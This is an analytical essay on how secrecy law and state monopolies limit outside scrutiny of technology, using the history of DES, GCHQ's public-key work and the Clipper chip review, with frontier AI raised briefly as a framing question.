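# When a technology's high end becomes state-only: what happens to outside scrutiny

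## What state-only technology is and what outside scrutiny needs

State-only technology is technology that only a government holds and uses, so civilians have no equivalent to examine. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. For some years the US government was also nearly alone in having strong ciphers, spy satellites, stealth aircraft and the means to collect telephone records in bulk. The question now is whether frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, will also become state-only.

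Outside scrutiny is the ability of people outside a program to find its errors and risks, and to make those in charge correct them. Researchers, judges and legislators do most of this work, and journalists and campaigners supply much of their material. Any of them can buy a product on open sale, hire someone to take it apart and publish its faults. If only a government has the technology, they depend on what officials release, leaks, lawsuits and whatever they can build themselves.

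A technology can be secret without being state-only, because secrecy is a property of information. The US Patent Office kept one cipher device secret from 1936, when the inventor applied for a patent, until 2000, by which time the device was long obsolete and students could find better ciphers in textbooks. Conversely, the atomic bomb's existence was public knowledge after 1945, but no university or company had one to test.

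Private firms build a state-gated technology, but a government decides or strongly influences who gets access to it. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a mild version. According to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, developers voluntarily share certain new models with the federal government up to 30 days before other partners get them. The firm's own engineers, and eventually its customers, can still find faults in a gated technology, and they have much more opportunity to do so than outsiders had with the bomb.

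### The legal tools that close a field

US law has several ways to close a field, and a single program may fall under more than one of them.

The most general is classification. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules. It was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system. Officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage its release could do. To see it lawfully, a person needs a security clearance, which the government grants after vetting, and a "need to know", meaning that their official duties require that particular information. So a top-secret clearance does not open every top-secret file, and a university physicist with no official role has no need to know, however expert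 she is. A booklet for cleared staff, hosted by The Black Vault, makes whoever holds a document responsible for checking these requirements.

The authority behind this system comes largely from the president. The Supreme Court has never directly addressed how far Congress may limit that authority, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022).

A special access program is a classified program with stricter access rules than ordinary secret and top-secret programs. In December 1987 Congress passed a reporting law for the Pentagon's special access programs, now section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. It required the secretary of defense to send the armed services and appropriations committees a yearly report with the total budget request for these programs and, for each one, a short description, its milestones, and its past and projected cost. A second yearly report had to justify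 each new program. A 1990 amendment barred any new program from starting until 30 days after the committees were notified.

If the secretary finds that including a detail even in a classified report would harm national security, the law allows the secretary to leave it out and give it only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. That is at most twelve legislators, counting the defense subcommittees. A later law set the two yearly reports to expire at the end of 2021, but the expiry did not apply to the 30-day notice.

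Information about nuclear weapons has its own secrecy rule, known as "born secret". The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the atomic program from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* recounts that Congress kept the Manhattan Project's rigid wartime information controls and turned them into a legal category, Restricted Data. Under the 1954 Act, as quoted in the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982), that category includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy.

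An official has to decide to classify information under an executive order, but the Atomic Energy Acts require no such decision. A bomb design is Restricted Data from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has no clearance and no government contract. Information leaves the category only after the Department of Energy, which inherited this role from the Atomic Energy Commission, finds that publishing it carries no undue risk (Counsel Stack, *42 U.S.C. § 2162*).

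The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the US government to keep inventions in patent applications secret. An inventor who wants a patent must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to build it, and that description could also be useful to a foreign military. Patent Office staff therefore screen applications and send the sensitive ones to a defense agency. If the head of that agency thinks publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, as USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes. The order blocks the patent and restricts or forbids disclosure for a year, and the agency can renew it every year. The mildest type of order mostly controls exports, while another treats the contents like any other classified material. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* calls it remarkable that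 these orders can apply to an invention that a private person made and owns without government support.

At the end of fiscal 2024 there were 6,471 secrecy orders in force, up from 5,915 four years earlier, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The latest count is 6,543, from *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026). This is a weaker source, a patent attorney's video, but its figure fits the trend.

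The Act is probably a smaller threat to independent research than these totals make it look. The Patent Office issued 356 new orders in fiscal 2024, up from 45 in fiscal 2020, but none of the 356 applied to a private inventor, and the largest group only controlled exports. Hansen reports 18 orders on private inventors for fiscal 2025. Most of the rest cover inventions by the government or its contractors.

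The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. The two exemptions that matter most here let agencies withhold properly classified records (Exemption 1) and cover records that another statute, such as the Atomic Energy Act, requires them to withhold (Exemption 3). The list of subjects that can trigger a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act shows how much depends on officials' judgment. Nestor (2026) reports in a law review note, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, that a FOIA request produced the 1971 edition of the list, which included solar generators and inflatable boats. Requests for more recent editions returned pages that were almost entirely blacked out.

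Finally, the state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit. It applies when there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would harm national security, and its modern form dates to the Supreme Court's 1953 decision in *United States v. Reynolds* (Garvey and Liu, 2011, *The State Secrets Privilege*). Only the government can claim or waive the privilege, and it can step into a suit between private parties to claim it (Congressional Research Service, *Abu Zubaydah and the State Secrets Doctrine*).

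An older and much narrower rule, from a suit over a Civil War spy's contract, stops a case altogether. *The State Secrets Sidestep*, an essay in a Cato Institute publication, argues that the executive branch has tried to blur the two rules, with some success. The difference matters because a plaintiff who loses one document can in principle go on with other evidence, which is impossible when the subject of the case is itself off limits.

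### What researchers, courts and legislators need

To scrutinize a technology, an outside researcher needs access to it or to a similar one, data about how it performs, and freedom to publish. An engineer who has built a similar machine can often tell which official claims are plausible without touching the government's machine. When a field has no civilian version, few people outside government get the training to make that judgment.

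Outsiders can lose access to data about a machine even when they know it exists. In August 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was ending its public reports on weapons tests and cutting its independent testing office. The Pentagon said the cuts would save money, while critics warned of costly mistakes. Either way, outside analysts have lost a regular source of test results.

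Freedom to publish lets other people build on findings and catch mistakes in them. The Patent Office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders between 1940 and 1945, and officials lifted most of them in 1945. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), drawing on work by the economist Daniel Gross, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 collected 15 percent more citations than those filed in 1940, which had been secret for longer. This suggests that secrecy slows later work, but ITIF cautions that the evidence is not definitive because officials did not choose the secret patents at random.

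Courts can open an inquiry only when someone brings a case. In a federal court, that person needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. Secrecy makes standing hard to establish, because people who cannot find out whether a program affected them cannot easily show that it hurt them. The plaintiff then needs evidence, which the state secrets privilege may exclude. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* describes a patent and copyright suit against the government over identification software that ended after the government invoked the privilege.

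The plaintiff also needs a legal claim, meaning a statute or constitutional right that the program violated. This limits what courts can do about technical risk in particular, because a secret machine may be badly designed and dangerous without breaking any law.

Private inventors under secrecy orders face several of these obstacles at once. Nestor thinks the orders may be unconstitutional prior restraints, meaning government bans on speech before it occurs, and that it is very difficult for an inventor to get that argument before a judge. The inventor can petition the Patent Office to lift the order, but the office forwards the petition to the defense agency for a decision. The inventor can also sue for compensation, a right that a 1980 House report called "more illusory than real". If the agency lifts the order before the constitutional question reaches a judge, the inventor may lose standing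 to raise it. Nestor thinks the law should preserve standing in that situation. The Patent Office expects about five petitions a year to lift an order, out of more than 6,000 orders in force.

Legislators have the strongest legal position of the three groups on paper. They need notice that a program exists, staff with clearances who can understand it, control of its money, and permission to speak about what they learn. Section 119 provides notice. Congress has also barred the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence from cutting off the defense committees' existing access to classified programs, a provision that appears in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119a*. Under another provision of the U.S. Code, secrecy agreements for contractors and other non-employees in intelligence work may not bar disclosures to Congress. The Code also forbids some smaller parts of the government,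 which other reporting laws do not cover, to spend anything on a special access program until they have briefed congressional leaders.

Congress is weaker on cleared staff and permission to speak. A member with a few hours a month for the subject cannot assess a radar or a cipher alone. When the Pentagon uses its waiver, only a handful of members learn the details. A member who learns something alarming cannot ask an uncleared expert for a second opinion. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, but each chamber can punish its members for revealing secrets.

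Formal rights to scrutinize also need someone willing to use them. In *The next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, Cassidy and Swick (October 2026) argue that Congress has to win back its oversight of the Defense Department after almost two years of aggressive executive action.

### Why governments keep such things secret

The case for secrecy is serious. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes the aim as lowering the chance that a person or a foreign nation obtains government information and uses it to harm the United States. A radar engineer who knows how a stealth aircraft scatters radio waves can start work on detecting it. A public report on a flaw in a weapon lets enemies as well as taxpayers learn about the flaw, which may take years to fix.

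Just knowing that a technology works can help a rival. A history of classification hosted by the Federation of American Scientists counts the bombing of Hiroshima as the first major declassification of atomic information. The explosion revealed that a fission weapon was possible, so other countries could then pursue one with confidence. An agency can still release information it has kept secret too long, but it can't easily take back a disclosure, so a careful official has a reason to keep information secret when in doubt.

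Nestor criticizes secrecy orders but accepts that the threats behind them are real. However, the rules that hide a design from a foreign engineer also hide it from a domestic one who might have found its faults. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error. But the officials doing the classifying are the first to apply that ban, and an outsider who suspects a breach usually cannot see the document that would prove it.

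### Three questions for every case

How much outside scrutiny a closed field keeps is a matter of degree, and three questions help to measure it.

1. **What could outsiders see?** The answer might be the machine itself, a civilian rival, a budget line, a leaked document or nothing.
2. **What did they get right or wrong?** People who work from fragments can raise false alarms as well as miss real dangers, and officials with the whole file make mistakes too. The fair test is what later disclosures showed, where there were any.
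3. **What changed as a result?** A correct finding that nobody in authority acts on leaves the danger where it was. Some changes that followed outside criticism also had other causes, such as cost or a foreign competitor, so the order of events matters.

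## The Data Encryption Standard and the end of the state monopoly on cryptography

Cryptography is the design of ciphers, and cryptanalysis is the breaking of them. Until the 1970s, nearly all American and British expertise in both belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, and its British counterpart, GCHQ. In *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, the NSA historian Johnson (1998) explains that amateurs such as Edgar Allan Poe had always dabbled, but only governments could pay for serious work.

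In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, gave cryptography a public theory, and universities began to study the subject, but there was still almost no civilian market for ciphers. Before 1972 cipher designs were military secrets and few civilians had expertise in them, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a short history by the US standards agency. A bank that bought a cipher machine could not easily find anyone outside government who could judge whether it was any good.

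### GCHQ's secret invention

In December 1997 GCHQ released *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, a paper by its cryptographer James Ellis, who had died a few days earlier. It describes how he and two colleagues invented public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic, and kept it secret.

Ellis was working on the problem of supplying keys. Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, so the armed forces of the 1960s had to print, guard and deliver keys in huge quantities. Everyone thought this was unavoidable. Then Ellis came across a wartime Bell Telephone report proposing that the person receiving a phone call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the callers would need no shared secret because the recipient was helping to encrypt the call. In bed one night, Ellis wondered whether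 written messages could work the same way. Within a few minutes he had proved that they could in principle, and he wrote up the proof in a secret report in 1970.

Ellis says he left the search for a practical version to others because his number theory was weak. Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, and gives out only their product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. Undoing this requires P and Q, and nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover them from a large enough N.

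For example, if P is 5 and Q is 7, then N is 35. To send the message 2, the sender computes 2^35, divides by 35 and gets a remainder of 18. The recipient needs a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by P and divided by Q − 1. That number is 5, since 5 × 5 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 6. The recipient then computes 18^5, divides by 7 and gets a remainder of 2, which is the message.

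Malcolm Williamson soon found a different method. Two people agree openly on a small number x and a large number q, and each picks a secret number, a or b. They send each other the remainders of x^a and x^b after division by q. Each raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number and again keeps only the remainder, so both end up with the remainder of x^ab, which they can use as a key.

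Outsiders found both methods within a few years. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published Williamson's method in November 1976. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described a system, now called RSA after their initials, that Ellis considered the same as Cocks's apart from superficial differences. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work. GCHQ had a lead of roughly four to seven years and then stayed silent for another twenty. Ellis defends this silence, arguing that a cipher agency gets the most value from its work by telling adversaries as little as possible, and normally reveals a secret only once it has nothing left to gain from keeping it.

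GCHQ's researchers, working in secret, may also have seen fewer uses for public-key cryptography than researchers working in the open. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argued that its GCHQ inventors missed its uses for managing keys and signing documents digitally. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Ellis's account, which begins with the armed forces' trouble managing keys. The claim about signatures seems better founded, since Ellis describes no GCHQ work on them.

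### How IBM's cipher became a federal standard

In 1971 Lloyds Bank in London asked IBM to protect the messages from its cash dispensers. IBM researcher Horst Feistel had already developed a family of ciphers called Lucifer, and the company formed a group under Walter Tuchman to develop the idea for banks. Around the same time the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), now NIST, wanted a single cipher for the US government's unclassified data and asked the NSA for help.

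The Bureau's first public call for designs, in 1973, brought little of use, and the NSA started its own design. Then a senior NSA official heard about Tuchman's work. According to Johnson, the agency gave Tuchman a security clearance and brought him in to work with it on the cipher. IBM submitted the cipher after a second call in August 1974.

NSA officials disagreed about whether to help with the standard at all. The people who broke foreign ciphers feared that a good public cipher would spread to Third World governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting the phone calls of the US government and defense contractors on a large scale. Those who thought protecting American communications mattered more won the argument.

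The Bureau published the whole design for comment in March 1975 and adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. DES splits a message into blocks of 64 bits (0s and 1s) and scrambles each block in sixteen rounds, using a 56-bit key. Each round mixes key bits into half of the block and passes the result through eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. The design can be public because the protection is supposed to come entirely from the key.

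Civilians therefore had a complete modern cipher to analyze, one that the NSA had helped prepare. Critics soon questioned the length of its key and the contents of its tables.

### Diffie and Hellman's estimate

In *Foreword to Cracking DES*, Diffie (1998) recalls first hearing of the plan for a national encryption standard over dinner in 1974. He reasoned that the NSA would not want a standard it could not break, but would be badly embarrassed if anyone caught it endorsing a weak one. When he saw the design in 1975, he thought the agency had got around this dilemma with a basic system that might be sound but had rather few possible keys.

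An attacker who has a piece of a message in both plain and encrypted form can try every key until one turns the plain text into the encrypted text. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 7.2 × 10^16. A chip that tested one key every microsecond would need more than 2,000 years to try them all. But the keys can be divided among many chips, because no chip's work depends on another's result. A million such chips would test 10^12 keys a second and try them all in about 20 hours. On average, they would find the right key after 10 hours.

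Diffie first guessed that a machine to break DES in a week would cost $650 million. He discussed it with Hellman, and by the time they published in June 1977 the estimate had fallen to $20 million for a machine that took a day. That comes to $20 for each of a million chips, including the rest of the machine. Richard Clayton of Cambridge University puts the cost of the 1977 design at about $50,000 per key if the owner spreads the price over one year. A large intelligence agency could have afforded that, but few criminals could.

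Each extra bit in the key doubles the work of trying every key. The same machine would need about seven months to try every 64-bit key and less than five minutes to try every 48-bit key.

The government's experts disagreed with the estimate. In August 1976 the National Bureau of Standards held a workshop on designing a large machine to recover DES keys. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) reports the figures discussed there. Bureau officials said a search on their existing machinery would take 17,000 years. Most participants thought a special machine would cost $10 million to $12 million, take two to ten years to build, and then need between six months and ten years to try every key. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day.

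The Bureau's figure of 17,000 years implies testing one key about every seven microseconds, which is not far from the speed that Diffie and Hellman assumed for a single chip. A million devices of that speed would finish in about six days. The real disagreement was over whether anyone could build a million cheap chips and keep them all running, and the figure had no bearing on that.

The NSA argued that the key was long enough. The agency certified that it knew of no statistical or mathematical weakness in DES and recommended that the Federal Reserve use it to transfer funds.

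### The machine that settled the question

Diffie writes that the 1977 paper started a game among cryptographers, who kept publishing better designs for a machine that nobody admitted to having built. Robert Jueneman, an engineer at a satellite company, predicted in 1981 that by 1995 a $10 million machine would find a key in two seconds. In 1993 Michael Wiener, of the Canadian laboratory Bell-Northern Research, designed such a machine down to the chips and circuit boards. In *Efficient DES Key Search*, Wiener (1994) estimated that it would cost $1 million and find a key in 3.5 hours on average. He used only mature technology, to avoid guessing about the future. Diffie repeats a remark that a director at Wiener's company could have hidden the cost in his budget.

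In 1997 the company RSA offered a prize for breaking a message encrypted with DES. Volunteers pooled their computers over the internet and won it in five months, after testing a quarter of the keys. In early 1998 another effort took 39 days, although it tested 85 percent of the keys.

Those contests showed that the search was possible, but an eavesdropper could hardly ask thousands of strangers for help. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, answered that objection by building a machine to do the search. According to *DES Key Search Project*, the machine had more than 37,000 search units on custom chips and tested over 92 billion keys a second. On July 15, 1998, it found the key to a new contest message after 56 hours, having tried about a quarter of the possible keys. Trying them all would have taken nine days. The project's whole budget, including design, was under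 $250,000. The machine cost about one eightieth as much as the one Diffie and Hellman had proposed and ran about a tenth as fast.

This showed that an ordinary organization could break DES in 1998. It does not prove that $20 million would have been enough to do so in 1977, when chips were far worse, and no public evidence shows that anyone built a machine to break DES at that time. But the critics had mainly argued that the key left too little margin for improvements in chips, and they were right about that.

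DES also stayed in use longer than its defenders had vouched for it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in 1978 that most of the scientists it consulted thought DES adequate for 5 to 10 years. In 1987 the NSA itself proposed a more sophisticated replacement, but banks had invested heavily in DES and asked for no changes, according to Johnson. The banks also kept using DES despite warnings from Diffie, who predicted in 1998 that people would go on using it for decades, despite its faults, because of all the equipment they had bought.

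### The Senate inquiry and the key length

The Senate committee had opened its inquiry in late 1977, after critics charged that the NSA had weakened DES and harassed researchers. Its staff had access that academics lacked. They interviewed people at the NSA, the Bureau, IBM and the National Science Foundation, which funds much university research, and studied more than 200 pages of documents. They wrote a classified study, and in April 1978 the committee published a four-page summary.

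The committee concluded that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". It added that the NSA "did not tamper" with the design, and that IBM had made all the decisions about the algorithm and had agreed that the key was more than adequate for commercial use. The committee said it could not settle the scientific dispute over how long a search for the key would take, and it recommended that the Bureau keep watching for advances in computing that could weaken the standard. Johnson writes that the NSA came away with a "clean bill of health", which did little to quiet the academics.

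Johnson's own history, written in 1998 for readers with clearances, later supported the critics on this point. The version that the NSA released in 2007 says that the agency and IBM "compromised on a 56-bit key", but censors had blacked out the sentences just before that. The NSA restored them in a later release under the 2009 classification order. According to these sentences, officials had asked whether a standard could be strong enough to stop everything except a massive brute-force search, yet weak enough to allow some kind of attack with very sophisticated and expensive techniques. The NSA then tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48 before they settled on 56.

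Diffie had guessed both the method and the motive in 1975, but the public waited more than thirty years for confirmation. The committee's statement about IBM was accurate, but its summary mentioned neither the 48-bit request nor the reason for it. The classified study may have covered both.

Johnson did not take part in the events, and he drew partly on an earlier in-house article. His title page also carries a disclaimer that his conclusions are not necessarily the NSA's official views. Still, an agency historian writing for colleagues had little reason to invent a motive that embarrassed the agency.

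There is a reasonable defense of what the NSA did, but nobody told users about the tradeoff. A 56-bit key protected a bank from thieves and commercial rivals, who could not have paid for a $20 million machine, and left the agency some chance of reading the messages of a foreign government that adopted the cipher. A company worried about a foreign intelligence service needed to know that the designers had deliberately left the cipher open to an attacker with a large enough budget, because the NSA was not the only such attacker.

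### The suspicion about the tables

The critics also suspected that the NSA had planted a trapdoor in the S-boxes, a hidden weakness that would let it read messages without searching for the key. They had some grounds for this, because these tables are the only nonlinear part of DES. The cipher's strength therefore depends on them, and the published standard did not explain how their values were chosen.

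In September 1976 the Bureau held a second workshop to get expert opinions on the cipher's mathematical and statistical properties. Branstad, Gait and Katzke wrote it up in *Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security*. According to the Senate committee's summary, the participants thought the algorithm was sound but complained that IBM would not share all of its design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA's tests had turned up sensitive information and that the agency had asked it not to discuss this in public.

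The explanation came from two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir (the S in RSA). Starting in 1988, they worked out a method called differential cryptanalysis, which they published over the next few years. DES combines message bits with key bits by exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they differ. Suppose an attacker gets two messages, a and b, encrypted under the same unknown key k. Inside the cipher they become a XOR k and b XOR k. The difference between those is a XOR b, because the key cancels out. The attacker can therefore follow the difference into the tables without knowing the key.

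The tables do not spread differences evenly. In one of them, the 64 possible inputs form 32 pairs with the difference 110100. An even spread would produce each of the 16 possible output differences twice, but only eight occur, and one of them, 0010, occurs for eight of the 32 pairs. An attacker who guesses that difference is right a quarter of the time. By chaining such guesses through the rounds, and encrypting enough pairs of messages that all the guesses in the chain are sometimes right, the attacker can work out the key.

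When Biham and Shamir tried this on DES, it barely worked. They needed about 1.6 × 10^14 messages of their own choosing, all encrypted by the victim's machine under the same key. The attack takes fewer operations than trying every key, but an attacker can run a key search on private hardware, while this attack requires the victim to encrypt more than a million gigabytes on request, which no victim will do.

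Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explained why. Don Coppersmith, who had helped design the S-boxes (substitution tables) at IBM, wrote that the team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, calling it the "T attack", and had chosen the tables to resist it. One rule said that no more than eight of the 32 pairs with a given input difference could share an output difference, so an attacker could predict the output difference of any table at most a quarter of the time. Other rules made a difference spread to many tables, on average at least 1.6 per round. If the predictions are roughly independent, a chain of them through twenty tables succeeds at most once in about a trillion tries.

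IBM kept these rules secret after discussions with the NSA. Publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

Coppersmith had an interest in defending his own design, and he said so in a disclaimer. But most of his case does not depend on trusting him. The tables were public, and other researchers had already worked out several of the rules by studying them. Biham and Shamir, who had no stake in IBM's reputation, found their attack impractical against DES. Johnson's history is also consistent with his account, since it describes the NSA strengthening the S-boxes against everything except brute force.

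The critics were therefore wrong about the trapdoor. Their inference was reasonable given what they could see, because the tables would have looked designed, and officials would have refused to explain them, whether the design hid a weakness or a strength. The NSA's silence left it under suspicion for almost two decades over work it had done well.

Other designers suffered more from the secrecy. The Japanese telephone company NTT proposed a cipher called FEAL in the 1980s. A cryptanalyst broke a four-round version in 1988 using some of the ideas behind differential cryptanalysis, and another broke the eight-round version by 1990 using the full method. IBM's designers had known how to guard against that attack since 1974, but secrecy kept the knowledge from NTT.

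### The NSA's attempts to keep the field closed

While critics argued over DES, the NSA was trying to stop civilian cryptography from growing, but it had few ways to do so. The "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons did not extend to ciphers, and no law stopped the government from funding academic research that might end the NSA's monopoly. Hellman had a grant from the National Science Foundation, and in April 1977 two NSA officials visited John Pasta, who ran the foundation's mathematics and computing division, to discuss the problem. Pasta thought academic freedom was at stake. He let the NSA go on commenting on the technical merit of proposals but refused to give it any control over grants.

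The Senate committee concluded that the NSA had not pressed the foundation to withhold money, although some NSA officials had expressed concern about certain grants. The grants continued, and Diffie and Hellman credited the foundation in a survey of cryptography they submitted in May 1978.

Reviewing proposals did not help the NSA much. It had seen Rivest's application for the work that led to RSA, but the wording was so general that reviewers missed the threat and sent it back without comment. According to the fuller NSA release, the result alarmed the agency because cryptologists inside the secret agencies had found the same technique about five years earlier, and the NSA still regarded it as secret.

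In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium in Ithaca, New York, that included papers on cryptography. He pointed out that US arms export rules covered cipher systems, and argued that authors would need government approval before publishing many of the papers. He wrote as a private member on plain paper, but Deborah Shapley, a journalist at *Science*, found out where he worked and reported that the NSA was harassing scientists. Alarmed researchers sought legal advice.

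The Senate committee found that Meyer had acted entirely on his own. Johnson agrees that Meyer acted on his own initiative, but adds that he had been pushing the same idea inside the agency, where officials were considering it among several others. The legal argument was weak because the export rules exempted published information and dealt more with trade than with scholarship. The symposium went ahead that October, and its papers included one on a new public-key system by Hellman and his student Ralph Merkle.

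In 1978 the Patent Office, at the NSA's request, imposed secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and on a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai, a Seattle inventor, and his partners. Both men went to the press, and the government lifted both orders within the year. The orders were legal, but the NSA had little to gain from them once newspapers were writing about the inventions. Davida became one of the agency's most persistent critics and testified at House hearings on its interference in universities.

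The NSA's new director, Admiral Bobby Inman, first tried to get a law passed. His chief lawyer, Daniel Silver, drafted a bill to create a US Cryptologic Board that could restrict sensitive information about ciphers for up to five years, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Johnson describes it as basically dead on arrival. Many in Congress and the White House wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade, and President Carter had given the Commerce Department responsibility for ciphers that protected unclassified information.

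Inman then turned to persuasion. On a visit to Berkeley he had what he called "a dialogue of the deaf" with the faculty, until a university official asked them to suppose that he was telling the truth. The mood changed, and they began to discuss compromises. In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director. He warned that the uncontrolled spread of cryptologic information posed serious dangers to the country, but accepted that the government might have to allow free exchange in all but the most difficult cases.

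The American Council on Education, a universities' association, then sponsored talks that led to a system of voluntary review in 1981. Authors could send papers before publication to a five-member board on which the NSA had a minority of the seats. Davida held out against any controls, but Hellman voted in favor because he had come to believe that a legitimate national security interest was at stake.

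The system did little in practice. According to Johnson, the board asked for very few changes, and authors could make most of them easily. In one case the NSA even helped lift a secrecy order on a patent application by Shamir. The agency also started funding cryptography research itself, and Hellman was one of the first to apply.

This was a much gentler arrangement than a censorship law, and some researchers thought it fair. But it could not have closed the field, because it bound only those who volunteered and had no authority over researchers abroad, such as Biham. It also came too late. The Federal Register had published the full design of DES in 1975, and the ideas behind public-key cryptography had been in print since 1976. By then companies wanted ciphers, universities were training people to design them, and the National Science Foundation was funding some of the work.

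Export restrictions were the government's main remaining way to control cryptography. Johnson writes that by the early 1990s DES was the most widely used encryption algorithm in the world, and that people outside the United States used it widely despite these restrictions. The NSA could no longer decide who learned cryptography, so it tried to influence which cryptography people used, beginning in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls with a secret cipher.

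## Clipper and Dual EC: secret designs reviewed by insiders and by the public

On April 16, 1993, the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen in when they had legal authorization. Phone makers could choose whether to use it. According to the ACM, a society of computer scientists, the NSA designed both the system and its secret cipher, Skipjack (ACM 1994).

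AT&T had been about to sell a device that encrypted calls with DES. In a review published by NIST (2014), Microsoft security manager Steven Lipner recalls that AT&T began making a Clipper version instead. One attraction was that companies could export Clipper devices with few restrictions.

### How the government kept copies of the keys

Each chip had its own identification number and permanent key. For every call, the two phones used a fresh key to encrypt the conversation. The chip encrypted a copy of this call key with its permanent key, added its identification number, encrypted the result again with a key that law enforcement held, and sent this bundle with the call.

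The government kept a copy of each chip's permanent key, split between two agencies so that neither could use it alone. Police who had recorded a call could read the identification number in the bundle and ask both agencies for their parts. They could then combine the parts to recover the call key and decrypt the conversation. Cryptographers call this key escrow.

Police access worked only if every phone sent a genuine bundle, which was one reason to keep Skipjack secret. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) explains that a manufacturer who knew the cipher could build phones that worked with Clipper phones but gave the police no access. Another reason was that Skipjack contained design techniques that the NSA used to protect classified information.

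Buyers of Clipper phones were worse off than DES users, who could at least study the whole design. To reassure them, the president promised to show Skipjack to "respected experts from outside the government", who would report publicly on its strength.

### The panel of five

NIST invited eleven people to review Skipjack. They had to get security clearances and agree to publish their findings without revealing how it worked, and six declined. The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of BBN Communications, David Maher of AT&T, and Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on DES. Some reviewers had ties to the government or to Clipper. Sandia is a government-owned weapons laboratory, and Maher was still working on AT&T's Clipper phone during the review.

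The panel first met on June 21, 1993 and reported on July 28. At a three-day meeting, Skipjack's designer described the whole cipher and the reason for each feature, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team explained how colleagues had tried to break it. The members then worked separately for about a month. Denning ran statistical tests on an NSA supercomputer, with suggestions from Hellman and programming help from NSA staff, and found no pattern linking the encrypted text to the key or the message. She also studied differential cryptanalysis, and the panel concluded that an attack using it would be no faster than trying every key.

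Brickell and colleagues acknowledged that their panel had no time to repeat the NSA's own evaluation of Skipjack, in which dozens of people had tried to break the cipher, many of them for at least a year. The panel concentrated on reviewing how the NSA had designed and tested Skipjack, so its confidence depended heavily on what the agency told it.

The panel saw no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack by trying every key in the next 30 to 40 years, or that anyone would find a shortcut. It also concluded that the cipher would stay strong if its design became public, and that officials needed to keep it secret only to protect police access and the NSA's techniques.

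### What open study found

Anyone could check the claim about trying every key, because it depended only on the key's length and the price of computing. Skipjack's 80-bit key has 2^80 possible values, about 1.2 × 10^24. The panel estimated that a $1.2 billion machine might try them all in a year, and assumed that computing costs would halve every eighteen months. At that rate, the same machine would cost about $1.2 million by 2008, fifteen years later.

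The panel reached its longer estimate by calculating when breaking Skipjack would cost the same as breaking DES did in 1993, which gave 36 years. It treated DES as safe because nobody had demonstrated a way to break it. DES was a poor benchmark, since that same year Wiener designed his $1 million machine for finding DES keys in a few hours. According to the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel, another contributor to NIST's 2014 review, NIST decided in 2013 that 80 bits of security were no longer enough. The panel was therefore most overconfident about how long Skipjack's key length would be sufficient, the one point that could be assessed without a clearance.

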